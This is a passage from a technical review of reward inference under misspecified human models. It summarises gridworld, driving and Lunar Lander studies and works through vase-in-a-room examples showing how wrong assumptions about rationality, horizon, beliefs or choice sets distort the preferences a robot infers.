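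GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored about 60 with one kind of evidence and 64 with both, not far behind people. But its scores on individual scenes had a correlation of only 0.37 with theirs. It was often right about different scenes than people were, so its agreement with them was a poor guide to its accuracy.

In one scene, the crumbs lay near one housemate's room, but the sounds indicated a long walk back from the fridge. People were less accurate when they had both kinds of evidence than when they heard only the sounds. Wu and colleagues suggest that people may have relied too much on the crumbs, perhaps because looking at crumbs is easier than counting footsteps. The crumbs may also have made them consider more explanations and become less certain. A robot trained to match human judgements would learn the same mistake.

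People may also share errors about when a trace is meaningful. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner describe a widespread tendency to see order as the work of an agent, even when no agent was involved. This tendency weakens or reverses when people can see that a natural force such as gravity could have produced the order. Knowing the physics therefore protects people from the same error a robot makes when it mistakes a steel vase for porcelain. People also seem to judge the owner of a messy room to be disorganised without reconstructing any particular actions. A model could match that judgement and still be wrong about Bob, who may want a tidy room but keep putting off the work.

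Eye movements can help test a model of how people reason. In *Multimodal inference through mental simulation*, Beller, Xu and colleagues asked people to infer from sight and sound which hole a ball had fallen through. Their model, which simulates the most promising possibilities first, captured both where people looked and what they concluded. This is stronger evidence about the process than matching people's answers alone, but people can follow the process faithfully and still reach a false conclusion.

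People also leave some traces as messages. They leave a coat on a chair to keep the seat, put an object in a doorway to stop others from using it, and display things that show how they want others to see them. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner note that these signals work because people expect others to ask why an object is there. RLSP does not model such expectations, because its simulated person acts only to obtain the reward from the room itself. If Alice put a chair in front of the vase to warn visitors, the robot might conclude that she likes having a chair there.

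Even the studies with a known answer tested only inferences about who acted. The housemates were programs that the researchers had instructed to fetch snacks or watch television, so they had no preferences to recover. None of these experiments directly tested reward inference by recording the rooms that real people leave, finding out independently what those people wanted, and comparing the two.

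## Experiments with deliberately wrong models of people

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that people's own reports of what they want also need interpreting. Researchers who study wrong human models therefore usually simulate the person. They choose a reward function, generate behaviour from it under one human model, infer the reward under another, and compare the result with the reward they chose.

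In nearly all of these experiments, the robot watches a person act. Some of the results also apply to a robot that sees only the final state of a room, because the calculation can be repeated for the room with the vase. Other results are only conjecture in that case.

### How reliably the person chooses

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, simulated twelve kinds of people in random gridworlds of 196 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. The robot modeled the human as some kind of planner and inferred the reward through a neural network that imitated that planner. The researchers then planned optimally for the inferred reward and measured the percentage of the maximum true reward that this plan earned. The table gives some of these percentages.

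| Simulated person | Robot assumes optimal choice | Robot assumes Boltzmann choice | Robot first learns the planner from tasks with known rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 |
| Naïve hyperbolic discounter | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 |
| The same, with Boltzmann noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 |
| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 |
| Overconfident, with Boltzmann noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 |
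| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 |

Assuming too much rationality hurt the results far more than assuming too little. A robot that expects optimal choices infers rewards that would make the person's mistakes worthwhile. An exact planner that assumed near-optimal choice also earned only 8.7 per cent with the Boltzmann-rational person, so the neural network was not the cause.

The same thing happens with end states. Suppose Alice has no habits, $w=3$ and $\beta=1$, and leaves 88 of 100 vases intact after one crossing each. If she were optimal, she would leave all 100 intact at any weight above 1 and none at any weight below 1. Only $w=1$, at which she is indifferent between the two paths, allows a mixture. A robot that assumed she was optimal would therefore infer $w=1$, however many more rooms it saw. Assuming the wrong $\beta$ within the Boltzmann rule is a milder error, because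 it mainly rescales the reward.

### Systematic biases

Chan and colleagues modelled eight kinds of irrational person by changing one part of the usual calculation of an action's value. One kind had an *illusion of control*, which they modelled by raising every transition probability to a power $n$ and rescaling them to sum to one. With $n=3$, a person treats an 80 per cent chance of success as 98.5 per cent. Others were optimistic, short-sighted or especially averse to losses, and one chose with Boltzmann noise.

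The researchers placed these people in 20 random worlds with ten states and two actions. There were 64 possible reward functions, and the robot watched up to 30 steps. They scored its posterior by the *log loss*, $-\log p(\theta^\star\mid\text{behaviour})$, which is low when the posterior gives the true reward a high probability. A robot that ignored the behaviour and kept its prior would score 6 bits, since $\log_2 64=6$. When the robot wrongly assumed Boltzmann choice with $\beta=10$, its loss could be higher than that.

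The worked calculation gives the same result for end states. Suppose Alice is equally likely to have $w=0$ or $w=3$, takes the detour from habit on 80 per cent of her crossings, and crosses five times. The robot sees only whether the vase is intact.

| Robot's model of the habit | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| Ignores the room and keeps the prior | 1.00 bits |
| No habit | 2.19 bits |
| Habit at 60 per cent of crossings | 0.90 bits |
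| Habit at 80 per cent of crossings (correct) | 0.84 bits |

The model without the habit does worse than no inference because it gives a probability close to 1 that Alice cares in many rooms where she does not. The model that includes the habit but gets its strength wrong does almost as well as the correct one. Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in many of their tests, where a robot whose model had the right type of bias but not the right strength did better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice. So did a robot whose model substituted one form of short-sightedness for another.

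A robot that allows for human bias can still do harm if it assumes the wrong bias. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and finishes late after several sleepless nights. A robot that attributes the lateness to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and might delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

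Learning the bias from data removes the need to specify it in advance, and on average it gave the best results in the first table. But the robot had 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards. The flexible network also plans less accurately than an exact algorithm. For naïve discounters without noise, this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. The learned planner scored 91.1 per cent, compared with 96.1 per cent for an exact planner that wrongly assumed near-optimal choice.

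### How far ahead the person looks

One gridworld in the study by Chan and colleagues has a small reward nearby and a larger one farther away. A person who looks no more than four steps ahead goes to the small reward because the large one is more than four steps away. A robot that assumes the person makes Boltzmann choices with a long horizon infers that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one.

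Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, varied the size of this error in three gridworlds. The simulated person could stop at a waypoint with a reward of 1 or take a more dangerous route to a goal with a reward of 3. The robot assumed the person's discount factor was 0.98, but it was actually lower. As the gap between the two values widened, the person stopped at the waypoint more often, and the error in the inferred value of the goal grew gradually, with no jump at small gaps.

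A person's short-sightedness can even help the robot infer their reward, if the robot knows how far ahead they plan. In a simulated driving task, Chan and colleagues gave the driver one of four reward functions and told the robot how many steps ahead the driver planned.

| Driver's planning horizon | Information gained about the reward, out of 2 bits | Similarity of a separately estimated reward to the true one (1 is a perfect match) |
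|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| 5 steps | 0.81 | 0.940 |
| 7 steps | 0.01 | 0.350 |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars regardless of their preferences. Those who planned fewer steps ahead merged only if they cared little about speed and otherwise left the road to overtake, so their choices revealed their preferences. In the random worlds, too, every kind of irrationality except loss aversion could, at some strength, make a person more informative than a rational one, provided the person was modelled correctly.

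This advantage may survive when the robot sees only the end state, but that is a conjecture. A driver who overtook on the verge and one who merged might end up in the same lane, and without tyre tracks the robot could not tell them apart.

A robot that infers Alice's preferences from the state of a room can be misled if it is wrong about how far ahead she plans. Suppose Alice plans only one day ahead, so she leaves a vase where visitors will knock it over next week. A robot that thinks she plans a month ahead will take the vase's position as evidence that she does not mind losing it. The wrong $T$ in the gridworld tests was a different error, about how long she had been acting.

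### What the person believes about the world

People also make mistakes because they misjudge what their actions will do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, simulated a person using scrambled buttons to move through a 49-square grid. Pressing "left" might move the person down, but the person chose each button as if it worked as labelled. The researchers then inferred the reward, computed a policy for it, and measured how much true reward that policy collected.

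A standard method that assumed the person understood the buttons failed to learn the reward. The method succeeded once the robot had learned the person's beliefs about the buttons from other tasks where it knew the target. Learning the beliefs and the reward together worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Having several training tasks also mattered, because with only one, the robot can explain every button press by supposing the person expected that press to lead straight to the target.

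A false belief distorts end states as well. Suppose Alice has $w=3$ but thinks the short path breaks the vase only one time in ten, when it always does. She expects to lose 0.3 on the short path and 1 on the detour, so she takes the detour 33 per cent of the time. A robot that knows the true risk and assumes Alice does too will infer $w=0.3$. It can recover only the product of $w$ and the risk she believed in. To separate the two, it would need rooms where it already knew one of them, just as Reddy and colleagues' method needed tasks with known targets. None of these studies tested this with end states.

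Reddy and colleagues also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players' actions made more sense if they believed the game ran slower than it did. Software that used this belief to translate their actions into what they seemed to intend helped them land more often and crash less. This supports the inference that the players held that belief, but the experiment did not test whether the software could recover an unknown reward.

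Sometimes the person and the robot act in environments that work differently, even though neither is mistaken. In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) studied a robot that learns how often a demonstrator visits each state and tries to match those frequencies in its own environment. Because the robot sees no actions, this is the closest of these studies to inference from end states, but the robot still has statistics for the whole path.

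In one example, a demonstrator aims for a good state with a reward of 1 per step but, with probability $\epsilon$, lands in a bad state with a reward of $-1$ per step. The robot's actions never fail. To match how often the demonstrator visits each state, the robot deliberately goes to the bad state with probability $\epsilon$, reproducing accidents as if they were intended. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, its expected discounted return is 7.2, compared with 9 if it always went to the good state. A robot that ignores the role of chance in breaking a glass makes a similar error.

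In general, Viano and colleagues prove that the loss from the mismatch is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\sum_{s'}\big|P_{\text{robot}}(s'\mid s,a)-P_{\text{person}}(s'\mid s,a)\big|$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. They suggest using the bound to decide how accurate a learned simulator has to be. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, guaranteeing a loss below 1 would require the sum to stay below about 0.0001 for every state and action. A household robot could not hope to meet that standard, though an ordinary error would usually cost much less than the bound allows.

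In the gridworld experiments, up to 20 per cent of the demonstrator's moves were random. The standard method got steadily worse as the demonstrator's environment became noisier than the robot's. A cautious version, which trains against an imaginary opponent that sometimes chooses the action, declined less but could do slightly worse than the standard method when there was little noise. Using it also requires a rough estimate of the mismatch between the two environments.

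### Options the person did not have

A choice reveals a preference only relative to the alternatives. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two infers that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

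The variant that Jeon and colleagues proposed, in which Alice chooses the end state directly, makes the alternatives explicit as a set $C$ of states she could have brought about in the time available:

$$P(s\mid\theta,C)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,\bar r_\theta(s))}{\sum_{s'\in C}\exp(\beta\,\bar r_\theta(s'))}$$

Here $\bar r_\theta(s)$ is the average reward over the histories that end in $s$. The robot sees the state Alice left behind but has to guess what else is in $C$. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inference worse.

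Suppose the robot finds a vase standing whole on the floor. It believes Alice could have broken the vase, left it there, or put it on a high shelf, but in fact she can't reach the shelf. Let the three outcomes have these average rewards:

| End state | Reward if she does not care ($w=0$) | Reward if she cares ($w=3$) |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | 0 | $-3$ |
| Whole, on the floor | 0 | 0 |
| Whole, on the shelf | $-1$ | 2 |

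With $\beta=1$ and only the first two options, Alice leaves the vase whole on the floor with probability 0.50 if she does not care and 0.95 if she does. Starting from even odds, the robot should raise the probability that she cares to 0.66. If the robot's model also includes the shelf, the probability of leaving the vase whole on the floor becomes 0.42 if she does not care and 0.12 if she does, so the robot lowers the probability that she cares to 0.22. After ten such rooms, the odds should be about 630 to 1 that she cares, but the robot with the shelf in its model puts them at about 330,000 to 1 that she does not.

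The original formula, which sums over histories, can lead to the same mistake. If the simulated Alice can reach the shelf, most histories in which she cares end with the vase on it. This is true even if the real Alice is too short to reach the shelf, does not know about it, or never thought of using it.

Freedman and colleagues used recorded demonstrations in four gridworlds to measure the effect of such errors. A simulated person picked the best path from one set, while the robot assumed the person had chosen from a different set. The robot's regret is how much worse it performed than it would have if it had known the person's true options, so negative regret means that the error happened to help.

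| Robot's list of options | Did the person have the best option on either list? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves some out | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds some | Yes | $-0.04$ |
| Leaves some out and adds others | Yes | $-0.001$ |
| Adds some | No | 0.228 |
| Leaves some out and adds others | No | 2.059 |

The first two results are exact opposites because swapping the person's list with the robot's turns one error into the other. Leaving options out also tended to make the robot overconfident, and adding them had the opposite effect. The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did not change the robot's plan. The last row includes a case with a regret of 24.7, in which the person may pick the best of several poor options and the robot may compare it only with better ones. The robot then infers that the person wanted whatever made the choice bad, which is the opposite of the truth.

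Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, because a longer list is more likely to include something worse than what the person chose. This makes the extreme case less likely, but it would not have helped with the vase, where adding the shelf caused the error. The error in their own test of a realistic bias had a similar cause. The simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot also considered a path that avoided both the goal and the lava around it. The robot's regret was 0.666.

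### When a small error stays small

All of these errors were fairly large, but Hong and colleagues proved that when actions are continuous, even a human model that is almost right can lead to a badly wrong reward. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, they construct a person whose policy is arbitrarily close to the model but whose true reward weights are far from the inferred ones.

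Suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the robot's model associates high numbers with a high weight. The person actually has a weight near 0 and behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, except for a strong attraction to a tiny interval next to 1. If the robot sees a choice from this interval, it infers a weight near 1. The person's policy is still close to the model's because the interval can be so narrow that the person hardly ever chooses from it. Hong and colleagues consider such a person contrived and the recorded choice unrepresentative.

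They also give a condition that rules this out. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards everywhere as the weights change, with a curvature of at least $c>0$. The squared error in the weights is then, on average, at most

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^\star\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^\star(\cdot\mid s;\theta^\star)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^\star)\big)\Big]$$

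where $\pi^\star$ is the person's policy, $\tilde\pi$ is the model, and the average runs over the states the person visits. With unlimited data, the reason is simple. The inferred weights fit the behaviour at least as well as the true weights do, and the improvement in fit cannot exceed the divergence on the right. If the fit falls away steeply on either side of its peak, a small improvement means that the two sets of weights are close together. This argument needs the condition only for the robot's model, although Hong and colleagues assume it for the person as well.

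The bound can be checked on rooms that Alice crosses once, where the end state reveals her action. If $w$ lies between 0 and 3, then $c\approx0.105$. When Alice is indifferent and follows a habit on 5 per cent of her crossings, the bound limits the error in $w$ to 0.25, and the actual error is 0.18. When she follows the habit on 80 per cent of crossings, the actual error is 2.76, but the limit is 3.8, which is wider than the whole range of $w$ and therefore uninformative.

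The condition can also fail in ordinary situations. In a small gridworld that Hong and colleagues describe, going up is the best move when the weight is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so seeing someone go up is consistent with two separate ranges of weights. The bound also assumes that the true weights are identifiable, so it does not cover the ambiguities in the earlier theorems.

Half of the argument also holds for end states in general. If the robot's dynamics are right, the real and simulated distributions diverge no more over end states than over whole histories, because discarding information cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. But the curvature may also shrink. When the vase stands in a corner that Alice never passes, $c$ is zero and there is no bound. Summing over histories can also create several peaks, since quite different preferences may leave the room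 in the same state.

Hong and colleagues also derive bounds for specific biases. The divergence grows at most in proportion to an error in the discount factor or in the person's beliefs about the dynamics, but the constants are very large. In their gridworlds, with five actions, rewards of at most 4 and a discount factor of 0.98, the bound multiplies an error in the transition probabilities by 100,000. The evidence that ordinary errors do limited damage therefore comes from the simulations.

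### Does better prediction recover preferences better?

Hong and colleagues trained a single policy to imitate ten people playing Lunar Lander and treated it as the true human. The robot had to infer where the landing pad was. Its human model followed the imitation policy with probability $\alpha$ and a near-optimal policy the rest of the time. As $\alpha$ rose, the model came closer to the imitation policy and the error in the inferred location fell.

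This result is encouraging, but the test made improvement easy because mixing in more of the correct answer corrects every part of the model at once. A real model might improve mainly in ways that have nothing to do with preferences. The players also tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The imitation policy could account for this because the researchers knew where each player was trying to land, but nobody has similar labels for what strangers intended when they arranged their rooms.

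Shah, Gundotra and colleagues provide a counterexample. They measured how well each method predicted a person's actions in new gridworlds with the same rewards but different walls. These are the results for an optimal person.

| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Share of possible reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimal choice | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Network trained to plan optimally, then adjusted to the person | 63.6% | 88.5% |
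| Network that learns planner and reward from scratch | 72.4% | 2.6% |

The method that best predicted the person's moves recovered almost none of the available value, while the worst predictor recovered nearly all of it. Part of the gap in prediction comes from ties, because several moves are often equally good and a method can pick a different one from the person. But ties do not explain why the network trained from scratch earned so little. It could put what it learned about the person into the planner instead of the reward, as one would expect from the impossibility result for unknown planners.

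The same question applies to language models trained to predict human choices. Such a model may describe behaviour much more accurately than the Boltzmann rule, but its predictions alone do not separate what people want from their habits and mistakes. To use it as a simulator, a robot would have to give it a description of Alice's preferences and have it predict the state in which she would leave the room. Repeating this for many descriptions and keeping those whose predictions match the observed room would be a form of approximate Bayesian computation (ABC). The inferred preferences would depend on how the predicted room changes when the description changes.

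Ordinary prediction tests barely measure this. Suppose Alice crosses each room once, acts out of habit on 80 per cent of crossings, and has a 50 per cent chance of caring about the vase. The table shows three simulators' average log loss when they predict whether the vase is intact, given whether she cares.

| Simulator | Predicted share intact if $w=0$ | Predicted share intact if $w=3$ | Log loss per room | Odds that she cares after ten intact vases |
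|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores her preferences | 91.5% | 91.5% | 0.42 bits | 1 to 1 |
| Exaggerates their effect | 75% | 99% | 0.41 bits | 16 to 1 |
| Correct | 85.4% | 97.6% | 0.38 bits | 3.8 to 1 |

The simulator that exaggerates the effect of preferences predicts slightly better than the one that ignores them, but it makes the robot four times too confident. A language model that had learned a stereotype of careful people could make the same error while still predicting well. Better prediction helps recover preferences only when the model gets better at predicting how behavior varies with preferences.
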